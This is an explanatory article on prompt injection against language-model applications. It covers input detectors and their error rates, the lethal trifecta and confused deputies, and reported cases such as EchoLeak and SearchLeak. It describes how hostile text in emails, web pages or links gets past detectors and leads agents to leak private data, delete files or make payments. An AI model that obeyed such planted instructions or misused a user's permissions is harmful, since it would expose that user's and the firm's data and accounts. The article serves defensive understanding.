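# What happens when hostile prompts get past the input filters of language model applications

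## What does it mean for a hostile prompt to pass an input detector?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies build these models into applications such as customer-service chatbots, email assistants and coding tools. People attack these applications mostly with hostile prompts, which are text written to make the model act against the wishes of its user, its operator (the business that runs the application) or its developer (the company that trained the model). Many operators therefore use an input detector, a component that inspects text before the model acts on it and blocks or flags whatever looks hostile. Sometimes the detector misses a hostile prompt, meaning that it classifies the prompt as harmless and lets it through.

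### The path of one request

In an invented example, an office manager asks the assistant in her mail program to go through the morning's messages and draft a reply to a supplier. The application builds one block of text from the operator's standing instructions, her request and the messages in her inbox, one of which came from a stranger. The detector scores this text, whole or in pieces, and either blocks it or passes it to the model. The model then produces either an answer on her screen or a tool call, which is a structured request for the surrounding software to do something, such as send an email, open a file or make a payment. The software carries out the call and returns the result to the model as more text, and the process continues until the task is done. A system that can use tools like this is called an agent.

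The detector's position on this path determines what it can check. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers, with a first screen on whatever the user types. The documents never go through that screen, so the design needs a second layer to protect against instructions inside them. With only the first screen, the office manager's polite request would pass and nothing would check the stranger's email. That isn't strictly a miss, because the detector never checked the email, but the result is the same for her.

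A human assistant would normally ignore an order in a stranger's email, but language models are much less reliable about this. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into the form fields of websites and the database ran them. Programmers fixed this by keeping the command and the user's data apart, so that the database can never treat the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, which includes the stranger's email as well as the operator's instructions.

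Developers label the parts of the text by source and train models to give some sources more authority than others. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer the source of text from its style, even when the label gives a different source. David C thinks the weakness may never go away entirely. OpenAI has similarly written that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

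### Who writes the text, and who gets hurt

In a direct prompt injection, the person using the application types the hostile instructions. The victim is usually the operator, as when a customer gets a shop's chatbot to give a discount that the shop never offered.

A jailbreak also comes from the user, but it targets the model's safety rules, to get the model to do something those rules forbid. When it works, the user gets what they wanted, and anyone harmed is likely to be outside the conversation, such as the target of a scam that the model helped write. One message can be both a direct injection and a jailbreak, and published test sets often mix the two.

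In an indirect prompt injection, someone who may never use the application plants instructions in an email, web page, file or tool result, and the model reads them while working for somebody else. David C gives the example of an applicant who hides text in a CV so that the recruiter's software approves the job application. The victim is the recruiter, who was only using the software normally. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term "prompt injection" for this third-party kind, so one company's figures may not cover the same attacks as another's.

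### What detectors look for

The simplest detectors are lists of rules that match known attack phrases. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) says they are fast and highly precise on familiar vocabulary. David C warns against depending on them because attackers can rephrase a prompt in endless ways.

An anomaly detector, in the strict sense, flags text unlike normal traffic. One common design turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and flags inputs whose embeddings are far from those of normal inputs. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method, and *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) gives a working example that measures how far a prompt has drifted from clean ones. People also use the term more loosely, as in *A Layered Security Framework Against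 Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, where "semantic anomaly detection" refers to a trained classifier.

A trained classifier learns from examples labeled hostile or harmless and returns a score for each new input. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching*, classifiers handle paraphrase better than rules do, but they also tend to flag legitimate questions about attacks. Some classifiers, called probes, use the guarded model's internal activity instead of the text. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested probes on six open models and found that standard ones flagged 41% to 80% of conversations without an injection. Better training examples cut this to between 4% and 27%. The usual test had missed the problem because a detector could do well on it using only the length of the texts and their position in the conversation.

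The slowest option is to ask another language model whether a prompt is an attack. Singapore's government technology agency does this live in public-service chatbots. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, compared the agency's judge with other detectors on 770 harmless prompts from real chatbot traffic and 159 attacks generated by an automated attacker. The judge now in service caught 87% of the attacks, missing 21, and took about a second and a half per prompt. PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, took 0.04 seconds and caught 16%. The team was testing its own design on a small private dataset, so the comparison may overstate the judge's advantage, though a gap that wide probably wouldn't disappear on other data. The figures for Amazon's commercial guardrail imply that it flagged about 767 of the 770 harmless prompts, which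 looks more like a setup problem than a fair measure of the product.

All four kinds have trouble with hostile text that reads like ordinary business writing. An anomaly score measures distance from normal traffic, which in an office includes requests to check a file, update a record or forward some figures. A hostile email can make the same requests in the same tone. Whether it is hostile depends on who sent it and whether the recipient would want the request carried out, and a detector can't determine either from the wording. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people into cooperating, and that input classifiers usually miss the fully developed ones. OpenAI likens detecting these attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

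### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Detectors make two kinds of error. A miss (a false negative) lets a hostile prompt through, and a false alarm (a false positive) blocks or flags a harmless input. Most detectors return a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and someone must choose the threshold above which the application blocks an input. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless inputs.

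Detection is harder because attacks are rare. Suppose an application receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are hostile, and its detector catches 95% of the hostile prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless inputs.

- It catches 95 hostile prompts and misses 5.
- It wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless inputs, which makes 9,999 false alarms.

The detector has now flagged 10,094 inputs, and 95 of them, or less than 1%, are hostile. A reviewer would go through about 105 false alarms for each real attack. The operator might well decide that this is too many and raise the threshold until the detector flags only 0.1% of harmless inputs. That leaves about 1,000 false alarms, but every hostile prompt that scored between the old threshold and the new one now gets through. So some misses are attacks that the detector scored as suspicious, but not suspicious enough to reach the threshold the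 operator set to limit false alarms.

### How detectors do in tests

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, September 2026) measures both kinds of error in seven detectors: three that Shire and Kim trained themselves, two off-the-shelf injection detectors, and two general safety classifiers. The benchmark contains 40,479 distinct prompts. A main corpus of 35,000 is used for training, tuning and ordinary testing. Five further sets serve as stress tests: harmless prompts that talk about security, disguised attacks, material from specialised fields such as law and programming, text in unusual formats, and a balanced mix of attack types.

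On the ordinary test, the best of the three detectors trained in-house, a version of the small language model DeBERTa, had an F1 score of 0.988 and flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, and its maximum is 1.) But when Shire and Kim gave it 872 harmless prompts from public collections that touched on security, instructions or related subjects, it flagged 31% of them. They then searched the whole range of thresholds for one that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging no more than 10% of these prompts. None of the three detectors had such a threshold, and the lowest average false-alarm rate they could reach was 23%. The DeBERTa detector gave many of these harmless prompts scores above 0.9, so it would still flag them if the threshold were raised slightly.

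Miss rates varied more. The two general safety classifiers caught only 37% and 42% of the attacks in the ordinary test. Another detector trained in-house was nearly perfect elsewhere but caught 44% of attacks phrased in programming terms. A plain list of rules, which Shire and Kim included as a minimum baseline, caught 3.5% of attacks and flagged 23% of the harmless security prompts.

They also calculated how often their DeBERTa detector's flags would be correct as attacks became rarer. If one input in ten were hostile, 89% of flags would be correct. The figure would fall to 43% at one in a hundred and 7% at one in a thousand, the same effect as in the invented example.

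The attackers in these tests didn't adapt, so in at least this respect the tests were easier for the detectors than real use. A real attacker who fails can try again with different wording, and *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* notes that evaluations often leave this out. The prompts were also single messages in English, and the home-trained detectors had been trained on the same kinds of disguise. Miss rates are likely to be higher against a persistent attacker.

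In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (May 2026), Akinrele and Gowda studied how detectors perform on traffic unlike their training data. They trained a range of detectors on 694 public prompts, then tested them on held-out prompts from the same sources and on three unfamiliar collections. The first collection mixed harmful requests with everyday instructions, the second mixed injections with harmless prompts that use attack-like words, and the third was a larger standard set of injections. A different detector did best on each of the three. DeBERTa had the highest overall score on the first, but a simple model that weighs words and word pairs beat it on the second.

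The table gives the share of attacks that DeBERTa caught when Akinrele and Gowda allowed it to flag 1%, 5% or 10% of the harmless prompts in each set. The last column is for LLM Guard, an open-source scanner that they used without modification.

| Test set | DeBERTa, 1% false alarms | DeBERTa, 5% | DeBERTa, 10% | LLM Guard, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 74% | 94% | 97% | 27% |
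| Harmful requests among everyday instructions | 34% | 52% | 59% | 21% |
| Injections among harmless look-alikes | 35% | 60% | 64% | 0.3% |
| Larger standard injection set | 10% | 29% | 45% | 33% |

The hypothetical detector above caught 95 out of 100 hostile prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At the same rate, DeBERTa would catch about 10 out of 100 on the standard injection set. The exact percentages are uncertain because the tiny training set probably explains part of the drop, and results among the look-alikes varied widely between training runs. The direction of the change is hard to doubt, though, because LLM Guard's results also shifted a lot, and its makers had trained it elsewhere.

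LLM Guard runs a classifier from the firm ProtectAI that also appears in two of the other studies. At its default threshold, the same classifier caught 86% of attacks in the ordinary test of Shire and Kim and 40% in the Singapore test of Le and colleagues. When Akinrele and Gowda held false alarms to 5%, it caught a third of attacks on its best set and roughly one in 339 on its worst. An operator can therefore learn very little from a vendor's catch rate without a description of the test traffic and the false-alarm rate.

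### A miss is not yet a harm

All these figures describe only the detector. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful once the detector passes it, and they exclude what happens downstream because that depends on the model and the application. The model may not obey a hostile prompt that gets through. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), another study of detection, counts an attack as successful only when the model visibly does what the attacker asked. Quoting, translating or refusing the hostile text doesn't count.

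The difference between the two measures can be large. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack, disguised as a routine office email, that worked half the time in testing. It also says that most of the attempts it knows of to extract secrets from ChatGPT conversations fail because the model refuses. Models are getting better at resisting hostile prompts. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that its Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the company Gray Swan. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the models that followed in September, notes a further gain against indirect injection. When a model does obey a hostile prompt, the damage depends on what it has permission to access.

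Two labels help to keep documented cases apart, and every case from here on carries both. The first is the status of the case:

- **Research demonstration**: researchers showed that harm was possible, and no victim is known.
- **Attempt in the wild**: someone found a hostile prompt in real use, with no confirmed damage.
- **Confirmed harm**: real people or organisations are known to have lost data, money or control.

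The second label records whether a hostile prompt is known to have passed a detector or whether this can't be determined from public information. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a known pass. In the undetermined cases, the application may have had no detector, the hostile text may have arrived by a route that the detector didn't cover, or the detail may not have been published. The two labels are independent because a research demonstration can defeat a detector in a product that millions of people use, and a confirmed harm can come from an application that never had a detector.

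## What decides how much harm follows?

A hostile prompt that gets past an application's detectors can do little harm in one application and serious harm in another, depending on what the model can read and do. For example, a prompt might instruct a model to find passwords and contracts and send them to an outside address. A hypothetical question-answering bot on a public library's website reads the library's published pages and writes answers on the visitor's screen. If its model follows the prompt, it finds no passwords and can't send anything, so the worst result is a strange answer. A hypothetical mail assistant, however, can read an office manager's whole mailbox and send messages from her account. If its model follows the prompt, her firm could lose its contracts and control of its online accounts.

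The detectors made the same mistake, so the difference in harm comes from the applications. The harm depends mostly on whether the model follows the instructions in the text, what data it can read, what it can change, whether data can leave the system, whether a person approves its actions, and whose permissions it uses.

### What the application allows

A model can leak only what it can read, but that is often more than people expect, because the conversation itself may be private. *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, from the browser company Brave, describes a test of Mozilla's web agent, Tabstack. Brave's testers asked the agent to summarise a web page that contained hidden instructions. The agent followed them to a form that the attacker controlled, filled it with the conversation history and submitted it. The attack did not require access to the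 user's files or mailbox. This was a research demonstration, and it is unclear whether a detector was in place.

An assistant with permission to delete files, run code or pay invoices can harm its user without disclosing anything, and some of these actions are hard to undo. Gray Swan runs a recurring public competition in which people try to hijack agents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, describes the competition's scenarios as targeting irreversible harms: stolen data, destroyed data, compromised systems and unintended payments.

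Operators can easily overlook ways for data to leave the system. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that any tool that can make a web request can send data to an attacker, even if it only loads an image. Removing an assistant's permission to send email may therefore not stop it from leaking data.

Human approval can stop a harmful action if the person sees what is about to happen and takes the time to read it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of its models in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The tests counted harmful outcomes with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model to ask the user before steps such as purchases. With the policy, unauthorised transactions by the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, but data leaks fell only from 14.1% to 8.8%. For GPT-6 Astra, data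 leaks stayed at a little over 4% either way. One likely reason for the difference is that a purchase is an obvious moment to stop and ask, while a leak can be part of a message the user wanted sent.

These tests weren't specifically about injection, and the result may be too optimistic for hostile prompts. The policy is an instruction to the model, so a model that has started to follow a stranger's instructions might skip the question. An approval step built into the surrounding software doesn't depend on the model following that policy.

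### The confused deputy

Ordinary access controls give little protection here, because the model acts with somebody else's authority. A stranger without an account can't get a contract directly from the firm's file server. But if his email gets the assistant to request it, the server receives a valid request from the office manager's account and sends the file.

Security engineers call the assistant in this situation a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that ends up using it for someone who lacks it. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates source code into runnable code) with permission to write in a protected system directory. A user without that permission named the billing file in that directory as the destination for the compiler's output. The compiler overwrote the billing records because it had no way to distinguish its own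 authority from the user's.

A language model is easier to confuse than a compiler because any text it reads may work as an instruction. Willison describes a case from May 2025 involving GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, and its connector that lets AI models work with a user's projects. Anyone can post a comment on a public project. An agent that read a hostile comment could use its permissions to open its owner's private projects, which the commenter had no right to see, and then publish what it found (research demonstration; undetermined).

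Direct injection can work the same way. A customer who gets a discount out of a shop's chatbot is using the shop's authority to set prices. The permissions of the agent's account, rather than the attacker's own, therefore limit the damage. If an agent runs under an administrator's account, anyone whose text it reads can in effect use that account.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", has a well-known rule of thumb for data theft. He calls it the lethal trifecta, and it consists of three capabilities:

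- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model
- the ability to communicate outward in a way that could carry the data to the attacker.

Willison argues that an agent with all three is easy to trick into stealing its user's data. He backs this up with a list of 17 reports, published between April 2023 and June 2025, of data theft through AI products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others. He presents them as research demonstrations. One of them, EchoLeak, is known to have got past a detector, but he doesn't record whether the other attacks had to get past one.

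He adds that the vendors fixed almost all of these problems quickly, usually by blocking the route that data took out of the system. This is decent evidence for the rule, because the models were presumably just as likely to follow the hostile text after these fixes, yet the thefts failed.

A later experiment shows how little an attacker needs when all three parts are present. Researchers at Smart Labs AI and the University of Augsburg built an agent that could search both a company's internal files and the web, a common combination in business software. As Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* reports, a single manipulated web page was enough to make the agent fetch internal data and send it to a remote server. (Research demonstration; undetermined.)

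The rule doesn't work as a general test of safety, though. Other harms need only some of the three parts, plus something that isn't on the list:

| Outcome | Untrusted content | Private data | Way out | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data reaches the attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Files disappear | Yes | No | No | Permission to delete |
| Money goes to the attacker | Yes | No | No | Permission to pay |
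| The user gets a false answer | Yes | No | No | A user who relies on it |
| A scam goes out from the user's account | Yes | No | Yes | Recipients who trust the sender |

Brave demonstrated one of these partial cases with Cotypist, a program that runs on the user's own computer and suggests text as the user types. Instructions in a local document made it suggest inaccurate text and display the user's login details among its suggestions (research demonstration; undetermined). Producing the false text required neither private data nor a way to send data out. The login details appeared only on the user's own screen, so they would be stolen only if the user sent the text to someone or another person saw it.

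Willison offers the trifecta only as a warning about stolen data, so none of this refutes him. But an operator who only cuts an agent off from the internet has addressed one row of the table and part of another, and the agent could still delete the company's records.

### A formula for expected harm

A simple formula puts the detector's errors together with everything that comes after them:

**Expected harmful events = hostile inputs × miss rate × obedience rate × chance that nothing later stops the action**

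Suppose the 100 hostile inputs in the earlier example arrived in one month, and the model obeys 20% of those the detector misses.

- 100 hostile inputs × 5% = 5 misses a month.
- 5 misses × 20% = 1 obeyed prompt a month.

This is the figure without later safeguards. If approval screens and other checks stop three out of four harmful actions, 0.25 harmful events a month remain, or about three a year.

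Each rate in the formula has to apply to the prompts that got past the previous step. The obedience rate is therefore the rate among prompts that the detector missed, which may differ from the rate among hostile prompts in general. Prompts that read like ordinary office correspondence may tend to fool both the detector and the model, which would make the real figure higher than the product of two separate test results. The real figure could also be lower, if the changes that get a prompt past the detector make it less persuasive. Operators would have to test the detector and the model together to find out.

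For the library bot, the last factor is nearly zero because the model can take hardly any harmful action. Its obedience rate is probably lower too, since its hostile prompts come mostly from visitors typing into it, and models resist these direct attacks better. According to OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. The mail assistant is exposed to indirect attacks every time it opens a stranger's message.

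### How often models obey

The 20% in the example is made up. Measured rates run from almost zero to over 90%, depending on the model, the task and the attacker. The table shows how often indirect injections succeeded in three tests from 2026. In the middle column, an attack on a scenario counts as successful if any of 15 attempts works.

| Model | OpenAI's own test, per query | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | PromptArmor's office tasks |
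|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 27.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 10.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | – | – | 91.4% |

The first column and both GPT figures in the second come from OpenAI. The Opus 5 figure in the second column comes from Anthropic's system card, as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The last column comes from *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark in which the security company PromptArmor plants attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio.

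In all three tests, GPT-6 Astra is far harder to hijack than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports similar progress, listing resistance to prompt injection among the largest safety gains of Opus 5 over Opus 4.8. The ranking between companies is much less certain. OpenAI used 1,810 of Gray Swan's attacks, while Anthropic, according to the news aggregator TechFeed, used 1,130, so their respective results of 8.5% and 2.0% aren't from the same test. On PromptArmor's tasks the order is reversed, with Astra slightly ahead of Opus 5, but the difference is within the margin of error.

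Developers who test their own models want them to look safe, while security companies that test them do better business when the models look vulnerable. PromptArmor, a security company, advertises its benchmark as having the highest attack success rates against leading models, and it bases its attacks on ones its staff found in their own research. In August 2026 another security company, Alice, published results that look even worse. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tested eight models as office agents in 147 hostile scenarios, and every leading model failed in most of them. Neither these figures nor the developers' own measure the chance of a real breach, which also depends on how many attackers there are and what they can do.

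The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. An operator who read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the model use a desktop. Based on a study of 14 models, *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes a cleaner comparison that changes one condition at a time and lets the attacker adapt.

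The harm also depends on whether safeguards are on. A second VentureBeat article reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 working in a web browser succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The safeguards stopped about 98% of the attacks that would have worked on the model alone. In Anthropic's tests of its Chrome browser agent with Claude Opus 4.5, earlier safeguards reduced the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, and an improved set reduced it to 1.4%.

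A rate measured without safeguards is an obedience rate and belongs in the third place in the formula. A rate measured with safeguards may already include the detector's misses, so multiplying it by the miss rate again would underestimate the risk. The Astra result on Gray Swan's benchmark is the second kind because OpenAI ran the test with safeguards enabled.

### Attackers who try again

The formula uses averages, so it doesn't show whether hostile inputs are spread across many targets or aimed at one. In the example, each hostile input has a 5% chance of getting past the detector and then a 20% chance of being obeyed by the model, or 1% overall. If 100 people each send one hostile email to a different firm, each firm faces a 1% risk. If one person sends 100 different emails to the same mailbox, and each has an independent 1% chance of working, the risk that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^100,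 or about 63%. In both cases, the model obeys one prompt on average.

Willison distrusts products that advertise a 95% catch rate because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt gets through. He considers 95% a failing grade in web security.

Real retries follow the same pattern, though less steeply. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that when Gray Swan tested the model against strong attacks, 4.7% of single attempts succeeded. Attackers succeeded 33.6% of the time with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those figures would have been about 38% and 99%. They are most likely lower because attacks succeed within a few attempts in some scenarios and keep failing in others, however often the attacker tries. The average may therefore not describe any particular application, and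 an operator can't tell from it how well their own would resist repeated attacks.

Attacks on newer models succeed much less often on the first attempt, but repetition still helps the attacker. TechFeed reports a success rate against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark of 0.2% for one attempt and 2% within 15. For Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, the rate rose from 17.8% for one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%, according to VentureBeat.

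Most of these figures come from repeated attempts with known attacks, but a person can also learn from each failure. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which an attacking model sees how the defending model responded and changes its approach in the next round. The defender remembers nothing from earlier rounds. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded, so a test that ended before the attacker could adapt would have made the defenders look almost immune.

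People can be persistent too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a round of the Gray Swan competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if it did harm and escaped the user's notice. About 3% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In total, there were 8,648 successful attacks, including at least one against every model.

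### When one event outweighs the rest

Counting events also hides how much they differ in cost. Suppose a harmful event in the mail assistant usually costs the firm $200 in staff time, but one in a hundred costs $1,000,000 because the attacker finds a password-reset message and uses it to take over the firm's bank account. The average event then costs about $10,200, and 98% of that comes from the $1,000,000 events.

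At three events a year, the firm has about a 3% chance of the disaster in any given year. In most years it will record three nuisances and a loss of $600, although its expected loss is over $30,000 a year. A manager who judged the assistant by its track record would probably conclude that it was safe. The library bot's track record would be a fair guide, because nothing the bot can reach is worth a million dollars.

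Harmful events can also happen together. Thousands of employees may receive the same hostile email, and if their assistants all use the same detector and model, a message that works on one will probably work on many. An average of one harmful event a month could mean one every month, or none for years and then several hundred in an afternoon. Results from the competition make the second possibility more plausible. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* identifies attack strategies that carried over to 21 of the 41 scenarios and worked on models from several families.

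## What private data has been exposed?

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's own mail, files and chats. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. A hostile email that worked in one of them would probably have worked in many others. In January 2025 security researchers built such an email and named the attack EchoLeak. It is the clearest public case of a hostile prompt getting past a detector in a widely used product (research demonstration; known pass).

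### EchoLeak: one email, no clicks

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) presents an attack scenario from researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security. The attacker has no login at the target company and can't talk to its Copilot, which only employees can use. All he needs is an employee's email address. He sends her a message containing instructions for Copilot, and the attack works whether or not she reads it. When she later asks Copilot an ordinary question about her work, it searches for relevant material, retrieves the attacker's message along with company documents, and follows the instructions. Private data then goes to a server that the attacker controls.

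Ravia writes that the attack could take anything in the model's context, which is all the text the model is given when it answers. That included the employee's chat history with Copilot and details that the application loads in advance, such as her name and her company's. It also included whatever Copilot had fetched for her question, which could come from her mailbox, her stored files, her chats in Microsoft Teams and the company's internal sites. The attacker didn't have to know what the company kept in these places, because the model could pick out the parts that looked sensitive.

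A single email could expose a lot this way, but not the whole mailbox at once. The attacker couldn't choose what the employee asked or when, and if she asked about the holiday rules, the context would contain mostly holiday rules. Aim Labs found a way to make the email turn up in answers on a range of topics, so he might not have had to wait long, but what he got would still have depended partly on her question.

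"Zero-click" here means only that the employee didn't have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything. She did have to use Copilot. As far as Aim Labs knew, neither a setting available to the company's administrators nor more careful behaviour by the employee would have prevented the theft. Willison counted EchoLeak as another case of the lethal trifecta.

Ravia names four safeguards that failed:

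- **The input detector**, which Microsoft calls an XPIA classifier, for "cross-prompt injection attack".
- **Link redaction**, which removes links to outside websites from Copilot's answers.
- **The content security policy**, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images and other material.
- **Source references**, which show the user which messages and files an answer draws on.

Ravia concedes that anyone could have read the email's instructions as meant for its human recipient, which makes such a message inherently difficult, though not impossible, for a detector to recognise. This is the same problem that ordinary-looking business text poses, here in a live product. He also blames a shortage of good examples of real attacks to train detectors on.

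After the detector missed the email, either of the next two safeguards could have stopped the theft, and the fourth might at least have revealed it. It is less of a coincidence than it looks that they all failed. Suppose that the first three each stop nine hostile emails out of ten, and that their failures are independent. Only one email in 1,000 would then get past all three. But an attacker who can test the safeguards separately needs an average of ten attempts to get past each one, or about 30 in total. Several layers therefore protect well against a careless attacker but much less well against a patient one. Aim Labs developed its attack in much the same step-by-step way. An early version needed a click from the victim, a later one needed the victim to accept an invitation, and the last needed neither.

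According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have received an answer to her question with what looked like a broken link or image in it. The answer wouldn't have mentioned the stranger's email. Most people see broken images every week and don't report them to the security department.

### How serious was it?

TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first "zero-click" attack on an AI agent* reports that EchoLeak received a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how much damage the flaw allows, but not whether anyone has exploited it.

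Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Partial repairs followed in April, and in May Microsoft deployed the full fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Labs made the flaw public on 11 June, under the identifier CVE-2025-32711. (CVE numbers are the standard public labels for security flaws.)

Microsoft said that it had no evidence of exploitation and that the flaw had affected none of its customers. Aim Labs knew of no victims either. The public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes an assessment that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, made three days after publication. CISA entered "none" for exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact would be total. These three sources may not be independent, since Microsoft runs the service and is best placed to search its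 records for signs of theft.

EchoLeak affected a real product, but only the researchers are known to have used the attack, and Reddy and Gujral conclude that private reporting and repair prevented harm. Some of their wording makes the case sound worse. They call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind and write that somebody had "weaponized" prompt injection to take data from a live product. Ravia's post is also partly commercial, since it ends by recommending a protective product that his company developed. The flaw was still serious. Microsoft confirmed and repaired it, and an attacker who had found it first could have read other companies' documents until it was repaired.

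### Why assistants can reach so much

A language model is trained on public text, which doesn't cover a particular company's contracts or meetings, so an assistant like Copilot looks up that information before it answers. It can look up only what it has permission to open, and designers usually give it the same permissions as the person asking.

This is a sensible rule for keeping data from colleagues who shouldn't see it. A receptionist can't open the payroll, so Copilot won't retrieve it for her. But the rule doesn't stop an outsider from using the assistant as a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its access, and Copilot has access to a great deal of data. Ravia calls the result an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text from outside the company directs the model to data inside the company without the user's consent.

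An assistant with a user's access can reach more data than most people would guess. Suppose the office manager from the earlier examples can open 20,000 emails and 40,000 shared files, and opens about 200 of them in a normal week. Her assistant can also reach the other 59,800, including a salary spreadsheet that somebody shared with the whole office by mistake years ago. Nobody has noticed because nobody browses to that folder, but the assistant searches everything she can open, so a question about pay could bring up the spreadsheet in seconds.

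A thief with her password could reach the same 60,000 items, but he would first have to log in, perhaps from an unfamiliar country, which might set off an alarm. Then he would have to find the valuable items himself. A hijacked assistant is already logged in and is good at finding them.

How much of this data an attack can take depends on who controls the search. In EchoLeak, the employee's question largely determined which documents Copilot fetched, and the attacker chose what to take from those results. If a hostile prompt can start its own search, any of the 60,000 items could be taken.

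### What other assistants could leak

Researchers later demonstrated that second, wider kind of access. The table compares EchoLeak with three later cases, each described below. No confirmed theft from a named victim is publicly known in any of them.

| Case | Made public | What an attacker could reach | What the victim had to do | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | June 2025 | Chat history, mail, files, Teams chats | Ask Copilot a work question | Research demonstration; known pass |
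| Superhuman's mail assistant | January 2026 | Financial, legal and medical messages | Ask about recent mail | Research demonstration; undetermined |
| SearchLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | June 2026 | Authentication codes, mail, calendar, files | Click one link | Research demonstration; undetermined |
| ReLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | December 2026 | Private data that the user could open | Ask Copilot a work question | Research demonstration; known pass |

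Researchers at Varonis, a company that sells data security, discovered SearchLeak. One click on a link could make Copilot's enterprise search tool look through an employee's mail, calendar and files and send what it found to an outsider. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so an employee who checked the domain would have seen nothing suspicious. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) warns that phishing filters might not have caught it either. After the click, the employee would have seen Copilot working for a moment and then perhaps an odd answer, but the data would already have gone.

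Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) lists the data an attacker could have reached: the text and subject lines of emails, who was attending which meeting and what they planned to discuss, and indexed company files such as earnings reports, salary information and acquisition plans. The attack that Varonis describes step by step took only the subject line of one email. The rest of the list is a reasonable but undemonstrated inference from the permissions that Copilot had.

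A single subject line can still expose a login code, because many services email these codes and put them in the subject. Login codes and password-reset links are probably the most dangerous items on the list, because they give access to accounts unrelated to Copilot, such as the firm's bank account in the earlier cost example.

Codes also expire, usually within minutes, while other data stays sensitive for much longer. An acquisition plan is worth stealing until the company announces the deal. A medical history stays sensitive for life, and the patient can't change it like a password.

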